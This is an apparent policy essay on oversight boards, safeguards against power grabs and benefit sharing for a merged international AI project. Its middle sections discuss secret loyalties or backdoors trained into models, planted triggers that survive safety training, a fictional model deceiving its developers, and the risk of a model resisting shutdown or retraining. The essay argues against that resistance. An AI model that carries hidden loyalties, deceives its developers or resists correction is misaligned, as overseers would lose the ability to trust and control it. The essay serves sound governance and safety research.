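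OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of the commercial company but can appoint and remove all its directors. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI's board in 2023 had no real veto over a specific decision like this one.

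The committee has to notice a problem before it can use this veto. By default, Altman or someone he designates decides, on the advice of an internal group, whether a model is safe enough to release. The power the agreement spells out concerns releases, so it may not cover a model that a few people use only inside the company.

Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, worries that the potential profits will dazzle them. OpenAI has partly addressed this concern. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation in September 2026, attends commercial board meetings without a vote.

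### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gives an outside trust the power to elect and remove four of the company's seven directors, and the trust kept this power after the share offering of November 2026. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company has tried to insulate the five trustees from any financial interest in it.

The co-founders control most of what remains. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company they own holds a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters and in elections for the other three directors. Outside investors therefore cannot outvote the founders, however many shares they buy. This protects the company's mission from impatient shareholders much more than from the founders. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the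 trust.

The trustees' independence is hard to judge. The founders helped choose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The trust's governing agreement was not public when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the arrangement, shortly before the offering. The trust did have a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Such notice gives the trustees useful information, though it comes from the company.

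In early October, the trust had no majority on the board because one of its four seats was vacant. The trust had chosen three of the remaining directors and shareholders had chosen the other three, and the company's rules at the time let the chief executive break a tie. A merged project could avoid this problem by naming reserve members in advance to fill any vacant seat within a few days.

It is also unclear who would decide on a dangerous release. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule sending such decisions to the board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the members of the board's safety and risk committee in October were the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Neither comes from AI research. The company also put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates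 directors, which stock-exchange rules allow because the trust controls the board.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. That seems fair, because although the trustees could replace a majority of a board that behaved recklessly, doing so would be a slow way to stop a training run.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency's board

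The IAEA's 35-country governing board has better information than either company's overseers. The agency employs its own inspectors, buys satellite images and receives intelligence from member states, which also fund it. But board members represent their governments, which can replace them at any time.

The board's main weakness is enforcement. In February 1993 it demanded access to two sites in North Korea where inspectors suspected hidden nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April the board found it in breach and referred the case to the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can block action. North Korea went on to test a nuclear bomb in 2006.

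The inspectors caught the discrepancy and the board acted on it within weeks, but the board could not enter the sites or switch anything off. A board for a merged AI project could have more direct power if chip licences needed its signature, because it could stop a training run by refusing to sign the next licence.

### The White House Accord

American companies have promised a modest amount of outside oversight. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control:

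1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes what they reveal.

The companies set dates for these steps in December. They will form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They only "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no binding deadline to finish.

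The Accord mainly gives directors better information. With an outside auditor's report, they no longer depend entirely on what the chief executive tells them. But as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*, the Accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the complaint is sound. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them, or leave its most dangerous model out of the audit.

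The Accord provides none of the other four powers. An auditor who finds a dangerous model cannot stop it, and a committee that demands repairs has only the authority the company already gives it. Trump called the commitments morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

| Power | OpenAI's board, 2023 | OpenAI's Foundation, 2026 | Anthropic's trust, 2026 | IAEA's board | The Accord |
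|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Weak | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| Veto over named decisions | Weak, apart from dismissing the chief executive | Strong for releases | Weak, because it acts through directors | None | None |
| Own budget and staff | Weak | Partial | Unclear | Strong | None |
| Protected tenure | On paper only | Untested | Weak, with one-year terms | Weak | None |
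| Orders carried out | Failed in four days | Partial, through a legal agreement | Partial, by replacing directors | Weak | None |

These scores are judgements, and some are uncertain because the companies publish too little. A merged project could combine inspectors and funding like the IAEA's with a veto like OpenAI's, extended to cover internal use. It would still need longer terms for board members than any of these bodies offers, and signatures that the machines check.

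### Rules and tests against a power grab

A board that looks only for accidents may miss a director who uses an obedient model to take power. The board therefore needs rules about whom the model may serve.

The founders should write these rules into the model's specification, the document that sets out how developers want it to behave. The model should have no special loyalty to any person or country, and it should refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, including the director, the host's head of government and the board itself. The founders should publish the specification so that anyone who notices the model breaking it can say so.

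This safeguard conflicts with protection against rogue AI. A model that judges which orders are legitimate might refuse a proper one, or decide that its developers are plotting a coup and resist them. The specification should let the model decline to help and report the request to the board, but never let it resist a shutdown or retraining. Someone plotting a coup could then try to retrain the model to remove the safeguard, so any retraining that affects the safeguard should require the board's consent.

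Auditors also have to check that the model follows the published text and nothing else. In 2025, Anthropic researchers and outside colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Earlier work at the company found that ordinary safety training often left a planted trigger in place, so retraining a suspect model does not guarantee that a hidden loyalty is gone.

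The board can measure how good its auditors are by having a separate team plant loyalties in test models. Suppose the team plants 30 and the auditors find them all. Auditors who miss one loyalty in ten would have only about a 4 per cent chance (0.9³⁰) of doing this, so the board could be fairly confident that its auditors do better than that. The result would hold only for loyalties like the planted ones, and an engineer at the project might invent a subtler kind.

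Stopping an engineer from training a secret loyalty into a model is easier than finding it later. The project should record every dataset and every change to the training code, and two people from different teams should approve each one. A second team could then repeat the last stage of training from those records and compare how the two models behave. Random variation would keep the weights from matching exactly, but if only one of the models favoured a particular government, the difference would stand out.

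### Watching the people at the top

Random checks of a project's logs may miss a small conspiracy, so reviewers should read all of the highest-stakes use. If 50 senior people each make 40 requests a week to the most capable model, ten reviewers can read every request by covering 40 each per working day. Reviewers should also read every request made to a model with its safeguards switched off.

Any job above a set amount of compute should need approval from someone who does not report to the person who asked for it, because reading the requests will not be enough once one sentence can put thousands of agents to work for a month.

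A legislature or court that has only an ordinary chatbot will struggle to check an executive that has the best model in the world. The project should give the executive, the legislature and the courts of each member state the same model on the same day. It should also reserve computing power for the weaker branches, because equal access to the model won't help them much if one ministry has a thousand times as many chips as they do.

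The board's own staff should read a parliament's requests, under a strict duty of secrecy. The reviewers must not work for the government that the parliament is investigating, because the logs would then show that government its opponents' plans.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI from several suppliers, so that one hidden loyalty cannot spread through the whole army. A single merged project can't offer this safeguard. The nearest substitute is to have separate teams adapt the model for the army, the police and the courts, but all the versions would start from the same weights and could inherit the same loyalty. For weapons, a member state might do better with a model from before the merger.

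### Separating the rules from the machines

The people who run the system should not also write its rules or test whether it follows them. A team that did all three jobs could publish a fair specification, train the model on a different one, and report that the model followed the published one.

MacAskill's plan for Forethought separates two of these jobs. The larger investing countries sit on a board of governors that decides what values the AI should have, and a contracted company builds the AI. The plan does not create an independent body for testing. Its draft treaty does mention an expert committee, which would decide, if necessary, when the project has developed AGI. The five-year deadline for permanent voting rules starts on that day, so a member that wanted to keep the temporary rules could try to fill the committee with experts who set a very high bar for AGI. To prevent this, the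 oversight board should appoint the experts, and the founders should agree on the tests beforehand.

Brundage argues more generally that where AI capabilities are located and who has power over them are different questions, so a project could concentrate the chips, researchers and models while many people decide how to use them. As an example, he notes that electricity companies tend towards monopoly, so governments make them serve everyone on regulated terms.

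Besides a public debate about acceptable risk, he wants governments and the public to help set the rules for the AI's behaviour. The higher the stakes of a decision, the more groups would have to approve it, much as the American states must ratify a change to the constitution. He also calls for a thorough investigation of any security or integrity incident, and for new leaders if necessary.

Brundage admits that attempts to spread control over a concentrated technology don't always succeed. The comparison with electricity is also imperfect, because the people running an advanced AI may be able to use it to plan a coup and out-argue the regulator, which a power company cannot do with its electricity. The groups that share a decision therefore need some physical control over the system, such as a share of the keys, before the project builds a model that could help its operators do without them.

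### How boards fail

| Failure | Early sign | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture by management or a government | The board approves everything for a year, or its members take jobs with the project | Single long terms, several appointing bodies and a ban on later employment |
| Dependence on the project's own AI | Members cannot explain a decision without the model's summary | Advice from other models and from human experts |
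| Decisions too fast to review | A growing share of approvals come after the work has begun | Work stops at fixed points until the board agrees |
| The board becomes the ruler | Members ask for the power to start things, or to extend their own terms | Powers only to stop, and outsiders who can remove members |

A board can usually be captured without bribery. Members who spend years with the project's staff come to share the staff's view of what is urgent, and the director learns which experts the members trust. Staggered terms at least slow a deliberate takeover. If nine members serve nine years each and one leaves every year, a government that gains control of all the appointments needs five years to fill a majority of the seats, compared with one year if members serve one-year terms.

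If a board never refuses anything, the project may be well run, or the members may have stopped reviewing its work carefully. The board can test its members by having its own staff submit a few deliberately flawed safety cases under the project's name and checking whether the members reject them.

Dependence on AI is harder to avoid, because the members will need help with evidence that no person has time to read. If the project's newest model summarises that evidence and has a hidden loyalty, it can control what the board learns. Before a merger, the board could consult models from several developers. Afterwards, it should keep an older model that auditors have studied thoroughly, and run it on machines that the project's managers cannot access. The older model will miss some things, so human experts should also analyse a few randomly chosen cases themselves, using the original records.

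*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario written as a forecast, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, illustrates how AI research could outpace an oversight board. By late 2027 in the story, a made-up company's AI agents get through about a year of research every week. At that pace, a board that took two weeks to study a proposal would be about two years of research behind when it voted. The board could keep control only if the company paused research at agreed points until the board gave permission to continue.

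In the scenario, a whistleblower reveals that the company's best model may be misaligned, and the government and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee. In the slowdown ending, one of the story's two endings, the committee restricts the model and brings in outside researchers, who confirm that it has been deceiving its developers. The company shuts it down and goes back to older models that are easier to monitor.

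The committee succeeds because it has nearly every power on the list. But company leaders and government officials sit on it, so it manages the same project it oversees. Once the company builds a safer and far more capable system, those few people control it, and the scenario raises the possibility that they use it to take power. The slowdown works well against rogue AI but doesn't prevent a power grab by the unelected committee.

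A board with real power would face the same temptation. Needing other people's goodwill restrains most people, but those who control a dominant project no longer need much of it. Seats on the board would also attract people who want power. The board should therefore be able to stop work but never to order it, and its members should have no private use of the most capable model. Two thirds of the founders should be able to remove a member for misconduct after a public hearing, but not because of how the member voted.

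A board with the power to stop the project could use it to control the project by demanding favours in return for approval. Members might refuse to approve a training run until the project hired their allies or favoured one country's hospitals. Like a founder that blocks a decision, the board should have to say what would change its mind, and it should publish its reasons with secret details removed. If its conditions have nothing to do with safety or the misuse of power, the founders should be able to ask a court or a randomly chosen panel to remove them. The model should stay off during the challenge.

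## Sharing benefits with excluded countries

The nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan have about 9 per cent of the world's population. Everyone else would be exposed to the project's mistakes, and most would have no say in its decisions unless their governments bought shares.

One reason to give these people part of the gains is fairness. A rogue AI would also harm people outside the member countries, and Hausenloy and colleagues expect the states left out of the race to suffer some of the worst damage from dangerous AI. If those states also accept a ban on training outside the project, they give up the chance to build their own frontier models.

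Sharing benefits also serves the project's own interests. In the plan he wrote for Forethought, MacAskill wants non-members to benefit so that they have less reason to steal the weights, cut corners in a race or threaten the project.

The two reasons for sharing benefits favour different recipients. Fairness favours poor, populous countries, most of which could not train a frontier model anyway. To prevent theft and racing, the project has to satisfy a few states with many chips or strong armed forces, and some of those states are rich.

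### What the project could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides what can be shared into development resources (such as compute), access to AI systems, and money. MacAskill's plan adds security promises, and countries that buy shares also get votes.

| What the project shares | Main advantage | Main risk | Can the project take it back? |
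|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Recipients choose what to buy | Officials may divert it | It can stop future payments |
| Access to models on its servers | Works at once for people with internet access | Misuse, and dependence on the project | Yes, within minutes |
| Compute | Local developers can build what their country needs | The same chips can train a dangerous model | Only with difficulty once the chips are abroad |
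| Weights of weaker models | Recipients can adapt and keep them | Users can remove the safeguards | No |
| Security promises | They address the fear of attack | Outsiders may be unable to check them | Yes, by breaking them |
| A say in decisions | Recipients can defend their other benefits | Slower decisions | Depends on the voting rules |

Some of these benefits are of little use on their own. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37 per cent were online in 2023. Chips are of limited use without engineers, who often leave for richer countries. Dennis and colleagues therefore suggest starting with digital infrastructure and with narrow AI applications for health care or farming, which are useful and hard to turn into weapons.

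Sharing can also make a race worse. If the project shares technology that helps a lagging state narrow the gap, that state may decide it now has a chance of winning. Sharing money carries less of this risk, though a government could spend it on chips.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a body that would acquire or develop AI for people whom the market serves badly. The paper also suggests, more tentatively, that giving states a legitimate route to powerful AI could reduce instability. MacAskill's plan has a limited version of this, in which non-members that follow the rules could buy cheap, restricted access to the project's models and trade in AI products. But the draft treaty reserves the right to buy frontier chips for members, so non-members would depend on the project for the best AI.

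### What a tenth of the profits comes to

MacAskill would split half of the 10 per cent reserve for countries in good standing equally between them, and the other half by population. Suppose the project pays out yearly profits of $1 trillion, and 190 states with 8.2 billion people qualify. The reserve then receives $100 billion a year, and a country with *n* people gets

$50 billion/190 + *n* × $50 billion/8.2 billion

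or about $263 million plus $6.10 a head.

| Population | Yearly payment | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $264 million | $2,638 |
| 5 million | $294 million | $59 |
| 50 million | $568 million | $11 |
| 1.4 billion | $8.8 billion | $6 |

The total is large by the standards of foreign aid, since rich countries gave about $212 billion in 2024. The payment of $11 a person would add about 1 per cent to national income in a country where people earn an average of $1,000 a year. But in January 2025 it would have bought each person little more than half a month of ChatGPT's standard subscription.

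The equal split favours tiny states, which makes sense if the aim is to win the support of many governments. It makes less sense as compensation for risk, because a person in a large country is in just as much danger.

A share of profits may also be worth nothing, because the project could sell AI to its members at cost or spend all its income on larger training runs. Dividends aren't on the draft treaty's list of major decisions, so the United States could withhold them with its ordinary majority. A fixed share of revenue would be harder to avoid paying.

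### Whether the money would buy restraint

Suppose a government thinks a project of its own would have a chance *q* of capturing profits worth *V* a year, at a yearly cost of *C*. If it cares only about money, it will accept a payment *B* and stay out of the race when

*B* > *qV* − *C*

With *V* at $1 trillion and costs ignored, $568 million is enough only if the country's chance of winning is below 0.06 per cent, or about one in 1,800. For a country with roughly China's population of 1.4 billion, the threshold is 0.9 per cent. China's best models are some months behind the American ones, so its government would surely rate its chances above that threshold. Including the costs makes the payment more attractive, but the military value of winning makes it much less so.

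The reserve would therefore mostly pay countries that were not going to race. The payments could still improve security, because such a country might otherwise rent land and electricity to a developer escaping the ban, or ignore chip smugglers. Several hundred million dollars a year might well outweigh what a smuggler could offer. The money would matter much less to a rich Gulf state that wants to be an AI power.

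Nuclear-armed states outside the project would be harder to reassure. Forethought argues that sharing should keep members from becoming overwhelmingly dominant over them. Russia, with about 145 million people, would get a little over $1.1 billion a year, but the money would not ease a fear that the project's AI could find and disable its missiles. A state with that fear would want safeguards it could check, such as inspectors at the data centres, advance notice of training runs and limits on military use.

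### How earlier bargains turned out

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the usual precedent. Most of its members agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

Nuclear suppliers kept this promise in part. The IAEA has helped well over a hundred countries with work such as cancer treatment and crop breeding. But Article IV doesn't entitle any country to a particular amount of help, and the IAEA's aid depends largely on voluntary contributions. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, supplier countries formed a group to restrict sensitive exports. In 2008 they exempted India, which had never signed the treaty. This gave a country outside the treaty much of the trade that members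 had accepted limits to get. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than many people once feared. It is hard to tell how much the promised benefits contributed to this, because alliances and threats also discouraged states from building bombs.

A 1994 deal with North Korea tied benefits to restraint more directly. North Korea froze its plutonium programme, and the United States promised fuel oil and two power reactors by about 2003. Construction ran years late, and in 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, so each side could say the other had broken its promise. The oil shipments stopped, and the reactors were never finished.

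Intelsat did better while the United States, its strongest member, wanted it to. The Cold War gave the United States a reason to serve poorer countries, and the system covered every inhabited continent by 1969. Intelsat also banned price discrimination, so when competitors forced it to cut prices in rich countries, poorer countries got the same cuts. According to Forethought, that was one reason rich countries stopped supporting it, and the end of the Cold War removed much of the American motive. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

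A treaty body called ITSO, which now has 149 member states, stayed on to check that the private company still served everyone. The company was supposed to fund ITSO but refused in 2019, according to ITSO's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), and the company's bankruptcy then suspended the arbitration ITSO had started. In 2025 the company gave ITSO too little information to determine whether it had met its public duties. ITSO's *Chairman Document Combining All Terms of Reference* (2025) adds that the contract protecting "lifeline" customers, those most dependent on the system, is no longer in force. Both documents give ITSO's side of the dispute, and relations have improved since another operator, SES, bought the company in July 2025 and agreed to fund ITSO until the end of fiscal year 2028. An AI project's founders could avoid such a dispute by giving the body that monitors benefits an endowment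 at the start.

Countries can weaken a promise to share benefits before there are any to share, as they did with seabed mining. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made minerals under the high seas the "common heritage of mankind" and required mining companies to sell technology to an international body and to developing countries. Rich countries objected, and a 1994 agreement removed that requirement. The United States still did not join, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining permits under American law. By the end of 2025 no company had begun mining these minerals commercially, so the International Seabed Authority had no mining revenue to distribute.

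The WHO pandemic agreement, adopted by the World Health Assembly in May 2025, is closer to an AI bargain because each side has something the other needs. Countries would share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers would share the resulting medicines. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give the WHO access to 20 per cent of their vaccines and drugs, at least half of that as a donation (World Socialist Web Site, 2025).

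Governments left the details to an annex, and the agreement cannot open for signature until they adopt that annex. IISD notes that the agreement then needs 60 ratifications. Governments missed the May 2026 deadline, and in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target. An AI treaty that banned outside training immediately but left benefits to a later annex could likewise leave poorer countries waiting for those benefits after they had given up their bargaining power.

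### Two proposals for AI

Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues developed, AI companies would promise to donate part of any enormous profits they earn. They would make the promise before knowing who will earn such profits, when its expected cost is low because each company thinks them unlikely. In the proposal's illustrative schedule, a company owes 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that.

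If world output is $120 trillion, a company with profits of $1 trillion would owe about $9 billion under the clause, compared with $100 billion under MacAskill's reserve. With profits of $5 trillion, it would owe about $770 billion under the clause, compared with $500 billion under the reserve. The clause suits a world in which AI has transformed the economy, but the reserve pays more before then.

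OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, but abandoned it when it looked expensive. The company had capped its investors' returns and promised any excess to its non-profit. It removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring, by which time investors wanted a normal share of the profits. The non-profit's 26 per cent stake partly made up for this.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an alliance of states instead. Its members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits, and use export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting them. Recipients could choose between subsidised access, help adapting models, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. A state that broke the rules could lose access to frontier chips and software.

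O'Keefe warns that a recipient must not be able to leave the agreement and keep chips or weights that it could use to build dangerous AI. This is the project's half of the commitment problem. He also thinks the scheme works best when private companies do most frontier development. In a merged project, every recipient would have only one supplier, which might also break its promises.

### Why a project far ahead would keep paying

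Suppose the payments cost the members $100 billion a year and prevent theft, sabotage and racing that would cost them $150 billion, so they gain by paying. If better AI then gives them defences that cut the expected damage to $20 billion, the payments cost $80 billion more than they save. The project's promises are therefore least reliable when its lead is greatest, which is also when excluded countries have the least power to object.

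Excluded countries need protection that does not depend on the members' generosity, even though a successful project might make its members so rich that they would hardly notice the cost of sharing. Rich countries have grown much richer since they accepted the UN target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 donor countries exceeded it, as Dennis and colleagues point out.

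**Equity held abroad.** A fund in a neutral country could hold the reserve's shares to prevent the members from quietly cancelling them. The members could still stop dividends, or issue as many new shares as already exist and so cut the reserve's stake from 10 to 5 per cent. Governments can also freeze assets within their reach, as Western governments did in 2022 with about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves. The fund would be safer if it also owned other assets. Dennis and colleagues describe a scheme in which a public body buys shares in companies throughout the AI supply chain and distributes the dividends internationally. Such a body could start buying shares today.

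**Chips placed abroad.** The project cannot vote to take away a data centre that is already running on a country's soil. MacAskill puts half the compute outside the United States, but in founding countries, so excluded countries would get none of it. At the price in the Centre for Future Generations blueprint, one year's payment to a country of 50 million people would buy about 6,000 chips. At the speed assumed earlier for JUPITER, these chips could in 100 days complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the threshold Anthropic now recommends to regulators. The project would therefore want controls on the chips, but it could also use those controls to threaten the host country. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, recommends building data centres in the Gulf with safeguards to keep the host countries from overtaking the United States in compute. A compromise is to let the project stop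 dangerous work at once but require a neutral panel's consent to keep the chips off for more than a few weeks.

Recipient countries could ask for more of the benefits before AGI and less afterwards. If they expect a 10 per cent chance each year that payments will stop for good, 20 promised payments are worth (1 − 0.9²⁰)/0.1, or about 8.8 guaranteed ones. A country should then prefer nine years' money now to a promise of 20 years' money. The 10 per cent is invented, and a project that is far ahead might be less reliable than that. Early payment shifts the risk to the project, because a government that already has the money has less reason to keep obeying the rules. Power lines, internet cables and clinics suit early payment because they are hard to take away or to use for training a dangerous model.

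**Rules built into the AI.** MacAskill's draft would prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country, and members would promise not to use the AI to violate other countries' sovereignty. The developers could train the model to refuse such uses and to report attempts to hide revenue from the reserve. Retraining could remove these rules, so excluded countries would need a representative among the people who must approve any retraining. The model should never enforce the payments itself, because people cannot correct an AI that resists its operators, even if it does so to protect poor countries.

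Intelsat's members also had a form of collateral, the valuable orbital positions and radio frequencies they had contributed. Since 2017, the treaty has allowed operators that accept the same public duties to take over these frequencies if the company misuses them or gives them up, according to a brochure by ITSO (2026). The United States and Britain license the frequencies, so even this safeguard depends on two governments. An AI treaty could similarly release recipients from the training ban if the project stopped paying. That would give the project some reason to keep its promise, but only to countries able to train a frontier model, and releasing them from the ban would restart the race.

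Early infrastructure and a diversified fund seem the most dependable of these mechanisms, because both work even if the project later breaks every promise. But neither gives excluded countries a continuing share of what a much more advanced AI produces.

### Who judges good standing

Under the draft treaty, a non-member is in good standing if it has verifiably not tried to train a model above the compute limit without permission, and has not carried out cyberattacks or "other aggressive action" against members. The members decide by a two-thirds vote whether a country meets these conditions. They save money when a country fails, which gives them a financial reason to rule against it.

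The draft leaves open whether a country has good standing until the members revoke it or only once they grant it. In the first case, the United States could use its veto to protect a friendly government that cheats, and in the second, to exclude a government it dislikes. Until other countries buy enough shares, the United States might be able to make the decision alone in either case.

A fairer procedure would presume that a country is in good standing and let independent inspectors establish the facts about training runs. Cyberattacks are harder to judge because governments often dispute who was responsible, so a member that accuses a country of one should have to show its evidence to a neutral panel. The treaty should drop the phrase "other aggressive action", which could cover almost any quarrel. During a dispute, the country's money could go into a separate account so that neither side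 gains from delay.

Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing for coercion. A state might restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. Or it might share a model freely until another country's hospitals and ministries relied on it, then threaten to withdraw it. The second danger is plausible, since the American export-control order of June 2026 cut off two models overnight for users everywhere.

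One test is whether a country ends up worse off than it would have been without the project. Offering a new medical model only to states that accept inspections leaves a state that refuses no worse off, but blocking chips it would otherwise have bought does make it worse off. Under MacAskill's plan, a country not in good standing loses both the extra benefits and all AI-related trade, which would be close to a general embargo once most goods and services involve AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a related scheme in which a state can be certified only if it restricts trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Some American advice is openly about bargaining. For example, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) has recommended using chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states".

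Supporters of attaching conditions to benefits can argue that a training ban without penalties would fail, and that one reckless developer endangers everyone. This justifies withholding frontier chips from a country that breaks the ban, but not withholding medicines or demanding support on unrelated matters such as trade or military bases. The treaty should list the permitted conditions and hold members to the same safety rules.

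The founders could also make part of the reserve unconditional. If only the half divided equally among countries depended on following the rules, a country of 50 million people that broke them would lose 46 per cent of its payment, and its people would keep the part they are owed for bearing the risk. A country of 1.4 billion would lose only 3 per cent, but money is unlikely to restrain a country that large anyway.

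### What excluded countries have asked for

Excluded countries have mostly asked for the means to build and govern AI themselves. In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali backed a declaration calling for a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa. In July, leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, called for the UN to have the central role in AI governance and for developing countries to have fair access to the technology.

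The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. Every member state can take part in the dialogue, whereas a 2024 UN report found that 118 countries were party to none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. In September 2025, an American official told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable compute. That sum is 3 per cent of what MacAskill's reserve would pay out each year in the example.

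MacAskill offers money and restricted access, but these governments also want compute, trained people and a vote. Money could pay for some of the training, but it wouldn't get frontier chips to a country that the treaty bars from buying them.

The talks on the pandemic annex show most clearly how developing countries want to secure a promise. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026) report in *WHA79* that these countries insist on legally binding contracts, signed when a company gets access to a pathogen. The AI equivalent would be a benefits contract that each government signs on the day it accepts the training ban. O'Keefe would go further and have the likely recipients help draft the whole agreement from the start. MacAskill would instead have a small group settle the terms and then invite everyone else to join, which is faster but leaves most of the world to accept or reject a finished treaty.
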